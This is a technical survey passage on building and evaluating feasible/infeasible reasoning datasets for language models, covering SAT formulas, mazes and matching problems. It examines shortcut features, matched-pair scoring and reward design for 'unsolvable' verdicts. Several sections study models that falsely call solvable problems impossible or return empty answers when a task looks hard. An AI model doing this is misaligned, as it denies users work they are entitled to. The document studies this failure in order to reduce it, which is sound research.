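Filtering instances by their number of solutions can make such features less revealing. In Hitori, a player shades cells of a number grid so that no unshaded number repeats in any row or column. No two shaded cells may touch, and the unshaded cells must stay connected. Grids with many repeated numbers are more likely to be unsolvable. Peng and colleagues keep a solvable grid only if it has exactly one solution. This removes the grids with few repeats, which usually have many solutions, so the remaining solvable grids look more like the unsolvable ones.

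Matched pairs go further and balance every feature that the edit leaves unchanged, without discarding any samples. In the problems about Alice, a builder could change the conclusion of one rule so that the chain of rules no longer reaches the statement. The two versions would have the same number of facts and rules, and the same rule lengths. The argument that joint balancing is impractical therefore applies to discarding random samples, not to generating matched pairs.

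Some inherent correlations also hold in real use, so a builder may not want to remove them all. For example, a factory with more orders is more likely to be unable to fill them all. But the strength of the correlation depends on where the problems come from. At six clauses per variable, almost every large random formula with three literals per clause is infeasible, while almost every one with four is feasible, because the threshold for four is about 9.9. A model that has learned to answer "infeasible" at a ratio of six would be wrong about nearly all the four-literal formulas at that ratio.

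## Tests for whether a model reasons or reads surface clues

A model can score well on new instances from the same generator without working out feasibility, because those instances contain the same surface clues as the training data. Five tests help tell reasoning from shortcuts, but each catches only some shortcuts, so a tester needs several.

### Training a classifier that can't reason

The test that needs the least compute checks the instances without running the language model. A builder computes simple features of each instance, such as counts and lengths, trains a small classifier on them, and measures its accuracy on held-out instances. If the classes are balanced and the classifier scores well above 50%, the features help predict the label, and a language model could learn to use them too. With 1,000 held-out instances, chance alone rarely moves the score by more than about three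 percentage points.

*SATzilla* (2011) describes a program that picks a suitable solver for each formula, and the features it uses are a good starting point for a baseline. They include the numbers of clauses and variables, how many clauses each variable occurs in, and the balance between its plain and negated occurrences. They also include the shares of clauses with two or three literals and the share of Horn clauses, which have at most one plain literal. A baseline should leave out the probing features, which come from running the first steps of a solver, because those steps can solve an easy formula.

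A classifier can score above 50% even when the generator left no artifact. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) trained classifiers on random formulas with three literals per clause, at the satisfiability threshold and with nothing planted in them. They generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables. At the largest size, an exact solver needed a median of ten hours per formula. The classifiers used 61 features that are quick to compute but can't solve a formula. Their median accuracy was between 68% and 76% and showed no sign of declining as the formulas grew.

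Two features did most of the work. One is the average imbalance between a variable's plain and negated occurrences. The other comes from a linear program that allows each variable any value between 0 and 1. It measures how far each variable's value is from the nearer of 0 and 1, and how much these distances differ between variables. Xu and colleagues built a tiny decision tree from the two features:

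1. If the distances vary more than average, answer "feasible".
2. Otherwise, if the plain and negated occurrences are clearly unbalanced, answer "feasible".
3. Otherwise, answer "infeasible".

They trained the tree only on formulas with 100 variables, and it scored above 65% at every size up to 600.

When a generator imitates random formulas, the right baseline for a classifier's accuracy on its output is the same classifier's accuracy on solver-labelled random formulas of the same size, rather than 50%. If the classifier scores 70% on the random formulas and 95% on the generated ones, the extra 25 points suggest that the generated formulas contain artifacts.

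A builder can also hide a part of each instance that the label depends on and train a classifier on the rest. In a formula, the builder could delete every "not". The pairs of Selsam and colleagues differ by a single "not", so the two formulas become identical and any classifier scores exactly 50%. In the formulas of Gal and colleagues, a classifier could still find the planted core, because its eight clauses share the same three variables. In word problems, the builder can blank out the numbers. If the numbers determine feasibility, a high score suggests that the wording gives the label away.

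A low score rules out only the features the classifier received. The features from *SATzilla*, for instance, don't include the number of clauses on the same three variables, so a planted core could go unnoticed. A language model might also pick up a clue that nobody listed.

### Scoring matched pairs

Giving credit for a matched pair only when both verdicts are right stops a model from scoring points by always giving the same one.

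| Behaviour | Single instances | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "infeasible" | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a fair coin for each instance | 50% | 25% |
| Answers "infeasible" at random 90% of the time | 50% | 9% |
| Gets every feasible instance and 60% of infeasible ones right | 80% | 60% |

Suppose a model is right on a share f of the feasible instances and a share g of the infeasible ones. If its two verdicts within a pair are independent, its pair score is f × g. A lower score means the model tends to give both instances the same verdict, and a higher score means it tends to get both right or both wrong.

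Zhang and colleagues made 70 pairs of infeasible and feasible formulas for each formula size. They sampled random formulas with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable and kept only the infeasible ones. To make a feasible partner for each, they flipped a literal in a randomly chosen clause. If the formula was still infeasible, they tried replacing a literal with another variable, then deleting a clause. They confirmed with a solver that each formula became feasible after one of these edits.

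With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had a single-instance accuracy of around 50%, and pair scores often fell below 20%. Random guessing would score 25% on pairs, so those models were mostly giving both formulas the same verdict. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 79% on pairs with 25 variables. It scored 35% with 50 variables, but only about a fifth of those runs finished within the time limit, so this figure is much less reliable.

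A pair score is nearly always lower than single-instance accuracy, so a gap between them alone isn't evidence of a shortcut. In a graph-colouring test with 30 vertices, GPT-5 was right on 77% of single instances and on both instances in 60% of pairs. It got 76% of one class right, which implies about 78% of the other, so independent errors would give a pair score of 0.76 × 0.78, or 59%. Independent errors would therefore produce about the same gap, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the usual measures overstate reasoning.

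Deleting a clause could also reveal the label. With 50 variables and 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable in steps of 0.1, the original formulas have 175, 180, 185, 190, 195 or 200 clauses. A formula with 184 clauses must therefore have lost one, which means it is feasible. The tested models are unlikely to have detected this pattern, but a model trained on many such pairs might learn it. Using only edits that preserve the number of clauses avoids the problem.

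Even a perfect pair score leaves room for memorisation, as the NeuroUNSAT network of Selsam and colleagues showed.

### Varying the core, the filler and the order separately

Larger formulas often have longer contradictions and more irrelevant clauses, and they take longer to read. If accuracy falls with size, any of these could be the reason. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) varies these three factors separately, using formulas with two literals per clause.

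Each of these clauses can be read as an "if" statement, so a generator can build a contradiction from two chains:

- (not a or b): if a is true, b is true.
- (not b or not a): if b is true, a is false.
- (a or c): if a is false, c is true.
- (not c or a): if c is true, a is true.

The first two clauses force a to be false, and the last two force it to be true. The generator lengthens the core by adding variables to either chain. It can also add filler on other variables and shuffle the clauses, neither of which affects feasibility.

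Three versions of a formula are enough to separate the effect of core size from that of length. The first has 75 core clauses, the second has 75 core clauses plus 25 filler clauses, and the third has 100 core clauses. The first and second differ only in the filler. The second and third are equally long, so a difference in results between them comes from how much of the formula belongs to the core.

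On infeasible formulas, Es-sebbani and colleagues found that filler had no significant effect and clause order had a weak but significant one. Overall size mattered much more. As formulas grew from 5 to 100 clauses, accuracy fell from 100% to 77% for Qwen3-Next 80B and from 92% to 40% for GPT-OSS-120B. On feasible formulas, where the models had to give a valid assignment, adding filler to a core of fixed size did reduce accuracy.

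If accuracy depends on filler or order, the model is responding to something that has no bearing on feasibility. The cause could be a shortcut or trouble with reading. When a language model rewrote each clause as a passage in a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy was about 25 points lower than with fixed sentence templates. The clauses were logically the same, but the models had to extract them from the story first. Output limits can also distort the results. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached the limit on 30.5% of its answers, and the study counted these as wrong.

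A model that has memorised small contradictions would also be unaffected by filler, so a tester should include core sizes that don't occur in the training data. Memorisation would probably make accuracy drop suddenly at unfamiliar sizes, while errors in following a chain would build up gradually as the chain got longer.

These formulas would need changes before anyone used them for training. A single generator produces all the infeasible ones, and in its cores every variable but one occurs exactly twice. A model could learn to recognise that generator's output instead of following the chains. Adding a feasible partner for each infeasible formula would help. In the example, changing the last clause to (not c or not a) makes the formula feasible, with a false and c true.

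### Testing on instances from another source

A model that has learned a generator's artifacts should be less accurate on instances of the same problem from another source, as the query-containment networks of Yehuda and colleagues were.

Testing on larger instances from the same generator is a weaker check, because a shortcut can work on them too. The decision tree of Xu and colleagues doesn't search for a solution or a contradiction, yet it works as well on formulas with 600 variables as on the 100-variable formulas it was trained on.

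For small problems, a tester can use every possible instance instead of a generator. There are only 1,820 ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 13 for the Game of 24 if order doesn't matter. The 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle has 362,880 positions, exactly half of them solvable. A complete set has no sampling artifacts, but correlations inherent in the problem remain. One class may also be much larger than the other, in which case a model could score highly by always giving the same verdict.

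A tester can also translate the same instances into another form. Zhang and colleagues turned their formulas into vertex-cover problems, where the task is to decide whether a limited number of vertices can touch every edge in a graph. The translation preserves feasibility, but with 25 variables, GPT-5's pair score was 79% on the formulas and about 27% on the graphs.

This drop has at least two possible explanations. GPT-5 may have relied on something specific to formulas, or the graphs may have been too long. In the textbook translation, a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses becomes a graph with 320 vertices and 565 edges. Testing a model on formulas about as long as the graphs would help distinguish these explanations.

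Consistent verdicts across the two forms are weak evidence of reasoning. Across all models, the verdict on a formula matched the verdict on its graph in 75.3% of cases, and the match rate was 80.2% for a translation into a packing problem. But a model that calls every instance feasible would give matching verdicts 100% of the time. The tester also has to check whether the matching verdicts are correct and whether both forms contain the same surface clue. For example, if infeasible instances are longer in both forms, a model could pass by judging length.

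### Asking for a solution with every "feasible" verdict

A model can guess that an instance is feasible but can rarely guess a solution, so the tester asks for the solution in a fixed format and checks it with a program. A verdict of "feasible" earns no credit if the solution is wrong.

Scores can fall sharply when a correct answer requires a valid assignment as well as the right label. Es-sebbani and colleagues gave models feasible formulas in which a few variables are free and each of the others must be equal or opposite to one of them. GPT-OSS-120B, on formulas with 50 clauses, and Llama-3.3-70B, on formulas with 10, both labeled every formula feasible, but they gave valid assignments for only 8.3% and 1.7% of them, respectively.

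Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with *SATBench*, a benchmark of 2,100 puzzles that present formulas as stories, such as deciding which musicians can perform in which genres. GPT-4o wrote the stories, and a solver checked that the formula recovered from each story had the right label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised 83.0% of the feasible puzzles it was given but gave a valid assignment for only 46.1%. The gap was smaller on infeasible puzzles, where the model gave the correct verdict for 66.4% and also a sound explanation for 61.1%.

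Some of the gap on feasible puzzles may come from how Wei and colleagues measured it. GPT-4o extracted each assignment from the model's written reasoning and treated any unmentioned variable as false, which could make a correct answer look wrong. People checked 100 examples and found that 93% of GPT-4o's assessments were correct. Requiring the model to list a value for every variable would remove errors caused by unmentioned variables.

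An invalid solution doesn't prove the model was guessing, since one mistake in a long assignment is enough to make it invalid. Valid solutions are only weak evidence of how the model reaches its infeasible verdicts, because it may, like NeuroSAT, search for a solution and answer "infeasible" whenever it fails to find one.

A tester can check a model's infeasible verdict on a formula by asking it to list the clauses that contradict each other. An exact solver can then check whether those clauses are infeasible by themselves, which is usually much easier than solving the whole formula. In *SATBench*, GPT-4o compared each explanation with one known set of contradictory clauses. A solver check is safer because a formula can contain several contradictions, and the model may have found a different one. Similar checks can provide rewards in training.

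### Reporting accuracy by class

Many models give a default verdict when they can't solve an instance, and overall accuracy can hide this completely. The table shows *SATBench* results for models from 2025 or earlier on its hardest puzzles, which have 31 to 50 clauses.

| Model | Feasible | Infeasible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 30.0% | 53.6% |
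| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% | 77.5% |
| Average of 22 models | 67.3% | 39.3% | 53.3% |

GPT-4o classified only 18.9% of the infeasible puzzles correctly. Wei and colleagues suggest that infeasible puzzles are harder because a model has to rule out every assignment. That may be part of the reason, but difficulty alone would push accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing, so GPT-4o must have favoured "feasible". DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern and did better on the infeasible puzzles.

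In the two-literal study, Llama-3.3-70B called 88.3% of infeasible formulas feasible, while the other six models did so for 10.5% to 34.0%. Llama was right on at least 93% of feasible formulas at every size, so it would have scored very well on a test set of mostly feasible formulas. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect with random three-literal formulas of 75 variables. At 3.5 clauses per variable, where nearly all formulas are feasible, most models were right almost every time. At 5.0 or more, where nearly all are infeasible, most were almost always wrong because they still answered "feasible" about as often.

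Models show the opposite default on other tasks. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models to match two groups of agents according to their preferences. In a stable matching, no two agents both prefer each other to their assigned partners. If agents can rank several partners equally, some instances have no matching that satisfies stricter versions of stability. Fast algorithms can identify these instances, so the labels are certain.

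The prompt told the models to return an empty answer if no solution existed. Several models recognised many infeasible instances, but they also returned empty answers for many feasible ones. Some models made this mistake more often when the number of agents on each side rose from 10 to 30. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to how hard a problem seemed rather than whether it had a solution. Giving feedback on wrong matchings and letting the models try again hardly helped, because an empty answer contains no mistake to point out.

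When the researchers removed the instruction about empty answers, most models stopped recognising infeasible instances. GPT-5.2 was less affected, though it also did worse with 30 agents. Without the instruction, the models could still have answered that no solution existed. The models' default answer also depended on the format. When they had to choose from a list of candidate matchings, they never picked "none of the above" for a feasible instance and picked it too rarely for infeasible ones.

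A tester should therefore run each instance with and without an explicit "no solution" option, and report accuracy separately for feasible and infeasible instances. In a related experiment that included underspecified questions, Hosseini and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 150 preferences and asked which of two items ranked higher. Without an option for "not enough information", it answered all the answerable questions correctly and none of the unanswerable ones. With the option, it got all the unanswerable questions right, but only 33% of the answerable ones. Its average over the two classes rose from 50% to about 67%, so the average alone would not show the drop on answerable questions.

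## How to mix feasible and infeasible instances and reward the verdict

A model's default verdict depends partly on what its training rewarded. If saying "impossible" often earns a reward, the model will say it more often, even if it gets no better at recognising impossible problems. A dataset builder influences this default through the share of infeasible instances and the reward for each kind of response.

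### The UnsolvableRL experiments

Peng and colleagues tested both choices with UnsolvableRL, a method for training language models on their dataset UnsolvableQA. The training set has 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems. They prompt the model to answer "unsolvable" if it believes no solution exists, and "beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning and likely to be wrong. The reward has separate parts for solving problems, recognising unsolvable ones and admitting limits.

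| Response | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | none exists |
| Wrong solution | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

The model writes 12 responses to each problem, and β is the share that are correct. The target τ rises from 0.4 to 1 over 400 training steps, and λ is a scaling constant. The model therefore earns a reward for saying it cannot solve a problem it usually gets wrong, and a penalty for saying so about a problem it usually gets right.

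After 320 steps, Qwen3-4B solved 69.4% of the solvable test problems, up from 43.4%, and recognised 87.5% of the unsolvable ones, up from 38.8%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved from 41.7% to 76.4% on unsolvable problems but only from 23.0% to 25.5% on solvable ones.

To separate the effects of the data and the penalty, Peng and colleagues trained four versions of each model for 120 steps.

| Training | 4B: solved | 4B: recognised | 1.7B: solved | 1.7B: recognised |
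|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 38.8% | 23.0% | 41.7% |
| Solvable only, no penalty | 57.7% | 62.6% | 22.2% | 68.8% |
| Solvable only, with penalty | 65.2% | 44.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Both classes, no penalty | 60.6% | 84.8% | 21.6% | 85.0% |
| Both classes, with penalty | 62.6% | 81.5% | 24.2% | 74.2% |

Adding unsolvable problems greatly improved recognition in both models. When these problems were included, the penalty raised the share of solved problems by 2 or 3 points but lowered recognition by 3 points in the larger model and 11 in the smaller one. Peng and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

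When training included no unsolvable problems, the penalty for calling a solvable problem "unsolvable" cut the 1.7B model's recognition of unsolvable problems from 68.8% to 4.2%. The reason may be how the training algorithm, GRPO, scores responses. It subtracts the average reward of the 12 responses to a problem from each response's reward, then divides by their standard deviation. Suppose that for a solvable maze, six responses give a wrong path and six say "unsolvable". Without a penalty, all 12 earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, each "unsolvable" earns −0.5, so the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Each wrong path then scores +1 and each "unsolvable" scores −1. The model learns to prefer a wrong path, and there are no unsolvable problems in training to reward it for answering "unsolvable".

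Training only on solvable problems without the penalty raised recognition of unsolvable problems in both Qwen models but lowered it to 4.1% in Llama3-8B. The rewards alone don't explain this difference, because "unsolvable" could not earn a positive reward in any of these runs. A builder therefore can't count on better reasoning to improve recognition. With both classes and the penalty, the Llama model recognised 46.3% of unsolvable problems after 120 steps and 58.9% after about 400.

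#### A default verdict on mazes

The recognition figures can also mislead. After full training, Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the solvable mazes, yet it correctly identified 95.2% of the easy unsolvable mazes and 79.0% of the hard ones. In the ablations, training on solvable problems without the penalty gave 93.6% recognition on easy mazes, and adding the penalty reduced it to zero. The model solved at most 0.5% of easy mazes with or without the penalty, so the penalty had changed its default answer rather than its ability to find a path.

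The results tables don't separate wrong paths from false infeasibility claims, so they don't show how often the model called solvable mazes unsolvable. Excluding mazes, the model's average recognition of unsolvable problems rose from about 25% to 72%, while the share of problems it solved rose from 32% to 36%. Some of the gain in recognition may also come from a shift in its default verdict. The 4B model's results are more convincing, since it solved 96.5% of the easy solvable mazes and recognised 98.9% of the unsolvable ones.

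### When calling a problem impossible pays

Peng and colleagues explain the penalty with a short calculation. Let p be the model's belief that a problem is infeasible, ε its chance of solving the problem if it is feasible, and ρ the reward for a false infeasibility claim. Attempting a solution then earns (1 − p)ε on average, and answering "unsolvable" earns p + (1 − p)ρ. Attempting pays better when

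$$(1-p)(\varepsilon-\rho) > p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{\varepsilon-\rho}{1+\varepsilon-\rho}.$$

The table shows this threshold for a hard problem and an easy one.

| Reward for a false claim | Hard problem (ε = 0.1) | Easy problem (ε = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| −1 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Without a penalty, a model with a 10% chance of success should call a problem unsolvable as soon as it is more than 9% sure. A penalty of 0.5 raises that threshold to 37.5%.

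The threshold is always lower for hard problems than for easy ones, so the reward encourages models to treat difficulty as a reason to declare a problem impossible. Hosseini and colleagues saw models do this in the matching problems. To make the threshold 50% for every problem, a builder would have to set ρ = ε − 1, which is −0.9 for the hard problem and −0.1 for the easy one. The builder could estimate ε from the share of correct solutions in each group, though Peng and colleagues used the same penalty for all problems.

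The penalty also has to suit the mix of classes. If a share π of the instances is infeasible, always answering "unsolvable" earns π + (1 − π)ρ on average. This is negative only if

$$\rho < -\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For a balanced dataset, the penalty must therefore be greater than 1. UnsolvableQA has 59 unsolvable mazes among its 159 training mazes, or 37%, so always answering "unsolvable" earns 0.37 − 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.06. A model that never finds a path earns nothing by trying. The penalty of 0.5 was thus slightly too small to remove the incentive for Qwen3-1.7B to call every maze unsolvable. (This leaves out "beyond my capabilities", which the fully trained model rarely used on mazes.)

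Larger penalties had only a modest effect. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 40 steps with different penalties, averaging two runs for each. Changing the penalty from −0.5 to −2 raised the share of solved problems from 47.0% to 47.9% and lowered recognition from 75.8% to 69.4%. GRPO's rescaling is a likely reason. In the example with six wrong paths and six false claims, a penalty of 2 gives the same scores of +1 and −1 as a penalty of 0.5. The penalty's size matters only when the group also contains other rewards, such as 1 for a correct solution. The thresholds in the table assume that training maximises the average reward, so they are only approximate under GRPO.

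#### Quitting is a different verdict

A reward for giving up can't replace a reward for recognising infeasibility. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with success chance q earns 2q − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only if q is above 50%. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward and rewritten examples of refusals reduced futile attempts from 65.5% to 7.0%.

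The rule depends only on the model's chance of success, so a feasible puzzle that the model solves 10% of the time gets the same refusal as an impossible one. This helps avoid wrong answers, but a user deciding whether to look for a better solver or change the task needs separate responses for the two cases, as in UnsolvableRL.

### How many infeasible instances to include

At one extreme, a builder can leave out infeasible instances. In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) train models only on satisfiable formulas and reward only a satisfying assignment. This training raised the share of harder formulas that their 7B model solved within three attempts from 36.1% to 64.2%. But the test formulas were also all satisfiable, so the results don't show how the training affected the model's judgment of infeasible ones.

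Shi and colleagues trained models with 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Because the dataset combines underspecified and contradictory problems, the results are only indirect evidence about infeasible instances.

Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable was enough for three of the four models to refuse between 73% and 90% of the unanswerable test problems, compared with 2% or less after training without such problems. This usually lowered their scores on each set of answerable problems by at most five percentage points, although the drop reached ten on a set of only 40 contest problems.

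Higher shares of unanswerable problems added less benefit and reduced accuracy more. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from about 80% at a 10% share to 95% at 30%, and stayed there at 50%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to 45% at a 50% share. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed between 50% and 53%.

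The fourth model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely learned to refuse with a 10% share of unanswerable problems but reached a refusal rate of about 90% with a 30% share. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces. A model that almost never outputs "I don't know" needs many unanswerable problems before it does so on one of them and gets the reward.

Guan and colleagues avoid this wait by rewriting failed attempts. They keep the model's reasoning, replace its wrong answer with a refusal, and add a summary of how far the reasoning got. The rewritten response gets a reward of 0 and the original gets −1, so every failure also gives the model an example of refusing. With provably infeasible instances, a builder could replace the wrong answer with "infeasible", which is known to be correct. But the reasoning before it would be a failed search for a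 solution, which doesn't justify the verdict.

Wrong labels can also affect the best share of unanswerable problems. Shi and colleagues had o3-mini rewrite answerable problems to make them unanswerable. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and found that about 87% of the rewrites were unanswerable. A larger share of rewritten problems therefore brings more wrong labels into training. Provable labels remove this source of error, so the best share for them may differ from 10%.

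### When infeasible tasks are rare

A dataset with equal numbers of feasible and infeasible instances gives a model practice with both, but infeasible tasks may be much rarer in real use. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability of infeasibility to certain tasks, and on balanced data 90% of those tasks are infeasible. If only 5% of real tasks are infeasible, the same evidence should lead it to assign a probability of about 32%.

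The calculation uses odds. A belief of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In balanced data the odds before seeing the task are 1 to 1, but in real use they are 5 to 95, so the model should multiply its odds by 5/95:

$$9 \times \frac{5}{95} \approx 0.47, \qquad \frac{0.47}{1+0.47} \approx 32\%.$$

If 50 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible, a model that gets 90% of each class right recognises 45 of them. It also wrongly calls 95 of the 950 feasible tasks infeasible, so only 45 of its 140 infeasibility claims are correct. For a claim to have a 90% chance of being correct in real use, where 5% of tasks are infeasible, the model would need to give infeasibility a probability of about 99.4% on the balanced data.

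In general, if π₀ is the base rate in training and π the base rate in use, the correction is

$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds in training} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

The correction assumes that real feasible and infeasible tasks resemble their counterparts in the training set. If real infeasible tasks have subtler contradictions than the generated ones, changing the base rate doesn't fix the model's probability estimates.

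If a model states a probability, the builder can correct it for the real base rate after training, but most of the rewards discussed so far train the model to give only a verdict. The builder could instead train at the real base rate. If that rate is 5%, though, 100 infeasible instances need 1,900 feasible ones, and a model that rarely says "infeasible" would learn slowly. The builder could also keep the balanced dataset and give each feasible instance 19 times the weight in training. With GRPO, the builder has to apply this weight after GRPO rescales the rewards for each problem, because multiplying them all by 19 beforehand leaves the rescaled scores unchanged. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested such a correction.

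### Matching the classes and varying the generators

The experiments support including infeasible instances and not using a penalty without them. The advice on matching feasible and infeasible instances is based more on arguments and known generator failures, because neither UnsolvableRL nor the mixing-share experiment varied how the two classes were matched.

One proposal is to match size and length before difficulty, because length can reveal the label. Matching by solver time can make size reveal the label too. Mu and Hoos found that exact solvers usually take longer on unsatisfiable random formulas than on satisfiable ones of the same size, so if a builder selects formulas that take equally long, the satisfiable ones will tend to be larger. It is safer to fix the size and include both easy and hard instances of each class.

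Hard feasible instances are especially important. If every feasible instance is easy for the model, its failure to solve an instance reliably indicates infeasibility during training but not elsewhere. Liu and colleagues move to harder formulas once their smaller model solves 50% of the current ones, or their larger model 75%. They tested this with satisfiable formulas. When training includes both feasible and infeasible instances, a builder could require the model to reach the target on each class separately, so that it can't advance by always giving the same verdict.

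Another proposal is to put both members of a matched pair in the same training step. An update that makes the model more likely to answer "infeasible" regardless of the instance then helps on one member and hurts on the other. An update that makes the model respond to the edit distinguishing the two helps on both. The builder should also keep each pair entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because a model may otherwise remember the training member and repeat its answer for the test member.

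The reward can also depend on the pair. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives credit only when both verdicts in a pair are right, but it uses this rule only for evaluation. As a training reward, the rule would stop a model from earning anything by always giving the same verdict. However, a model that got only one verdict right would also earn nothing, so learning could be slow at first.

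The NeuroUNSAT network of Selsam and colleagues memorised its three planted contradictions, which is a reason to use several generators. Different constructions make such memorisation less useful, as long as each generator supplies both feasible and infeasible formulas. If one generator makes only feasible formulas and another only infeasible ones, the model can learn to recognise the generator.

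### Rewarding a proof instead of a verdict

A stricter approach rewards the model only for a solution or for a proof of infeasibility that a checker accepts, as in theorem proving with checked proofs and disproofs. Wrong labels then do no harm, and the model gets no reward for false infeasibility claims, guesses or default verdicts.

This removes the need for a penalty, but it can bias the model in the other direction. Let δ be the chance that the model finds a valid proof if the instance is infeasible. Searching for a solution earns (1 − p)ε on average and searching for a proof earns pδ, so if the model has time for only one, it should look for a solution when

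$$p < \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\delta}.$$

If both chances are 10%, the threshold is 50%. If proofs are ten times as hard to find, so that δ is 1%, the model should look for a solution unless it is at least 91% sure that none exists, so it may keep searching for solutions to problems it has good reason to think are impossible.

Training on proofs can also help a model learn from fewer examples. *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) presents NeuRes, a neural network that searches for a satisfying assignment and a refutation in parallel. At each step it combines two clauses, such as (a or b) and (not a or c), into a new one, here (b or c). It reports "unsatisfiable" only when these steps produce a contradiction, so its verdicts are never false, though it can run out of steps before reaching one.

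NeuRes used the same type of formulas as Selsam and colleagues' NeuroSAT, which learned from yes-or-no labels. NeuRes reached higher accuracy with thousands of training formulas instead of millions. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of proofs, because the two networks have different designs and NeuRes learned by imitating a solver's steps, not from a reward. But a network can learn from many steps in each proof, compared with one bit from a verdict.

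Ghanem and colleagues also found that their network could produce shorter proofs than the solver whose proofs it was trained on. Whenever it did, they replaced the solver's proof in the training data with the shorter one. This reduced the total size of the proofs by about 32%.

#### What counts as a proof

The checker's requirements determine what the model learns. Suppose the model must list an unsatisfiable core, and an exact solver checks whether the listed clauses are contradictory. If the formula is infeasible, the model can pass by listing every clause, which shows no more than answering "infeasible" would. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by requiring a minimal core, which becomes satisfiable if any clause is removed.

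That task was much harder for language models than giving a verdict or an assignment. Almost every model was least accurate at finding minimal cores and at finding minimal sets of clauses whose removal makes a formula satisfiable. Zhao and colleagues didn't use either task for training. They trained models to find satisfying assignments and, for unsatisfiable formulas, assignments that satisfy as many clauses as possible. A program can check the second kind of assignment, but such an assignment doesn't prove infeasibility.

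A less demanding reward gives some credit for a bare verdict and more for a reason. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this for unanswerable questions. A model earns 0.3 for declining to answer and the full reward only if it also correctly explains what information is missing. Declining an answerable question earns −1. If a model can't give the reason and has a 10% chance of solving the question if it is answerable, it should decline only when it is more than 79% sure that the question is unanswerable. However, another model judges the explanation and can accept a mistaken one. For provably infeasible instances, a proof checker could replace that judge.

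### When proofs are too long to write

Some infeasible instances have certificates that a language model could easily write, while others don't.

| Infeasible instance | Certificate | Suitable as a required answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program with 41 conflicting rows | 41 weights | Yes |
| Blocked maze | The list of cells reachable from the start | Yes, unless the maze is very large |
| Formula with a planted eight-clause core | A seven-step refutation | Yes |
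| Game of 24 with six numbers | A check of about 31 million expressions, unless a shorter argument exists | Usually not |
| Large random formula near the satisfiability threshold | A refutation found by a solver | Usually not |

Even moderately long proofs are hard to generate if one error makes them invalid. *SCOPE* (2026) reports a small language model that predicted 96.4% of tokens correctly on held-out proofs from its training distribution, but passed none of the problems in a test with longer chains of reasoning. If errors were independent, a model with this accuracy would write a flawless 100-token proof about 2.5% of the time and a flawless 500-token proof about once in 100 million attempts. Reinforcement learning would then have almost no correct proofs to reward. In later versions of the system, the model chooses the steps and a compiler writes the proof text.

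A solver can do even more of the work, so that the model no longer has to write the refutation. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write a problem in a formal language, run the solver Z3, and correct the formal version using its feedback. If the model translates the problem incorrectly, however, Z3 may give a correct verdict on the wrong problem. The paper therefore evaluates the quality of the programs as well as the final answers. A builder who generated the problem from stored constraints could go further and reward only proofs that hold for those constraints.

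Partial credit can help when complete proofs are rare. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026) uses it to train a model to help prove that a property of a hardware design always holds. This is like proving that a planning task has no plan, with a violation of the property as the goal. The model proposes helper statements that make the main proof easier. The reward starts from the fraction of the proof work completed and subtracts a penalty for the share of helpers that are false. The training tasks also include proofs with the top two, four or six layers removed, so the model can start with nearly finished proofs.

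Partial credit has its own risks. Li and colleagues give the easier of their two targets a smaller weight because the model might otherwise concentrate on short, easy proofs. They also found that a wrong counterexample can be rewarded, because the prover may use a different one from the one the other model proposed. For the theorem about ac = bc, the proposal could be a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, which doesn't work. If the prover uses b = 2 instead, Lean accepts the proof and the bad proposal is still rewarded. To prevent this, the checker would also have to compare the values in the proof with those in the proposal.

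When an infeasible instance has no practical certificate, the builder can only reward the verdict. An exact solver can still provide labels that are certain to be correct, as with the six-number Game of 24, but the builder must then choose a penalty that suits the mix of feasible and infeasible instances and measure false claims of infeasibility separately. Leaving these instances out avoids that difficulty, but the model then trains only on infeasible instances with short explanations.

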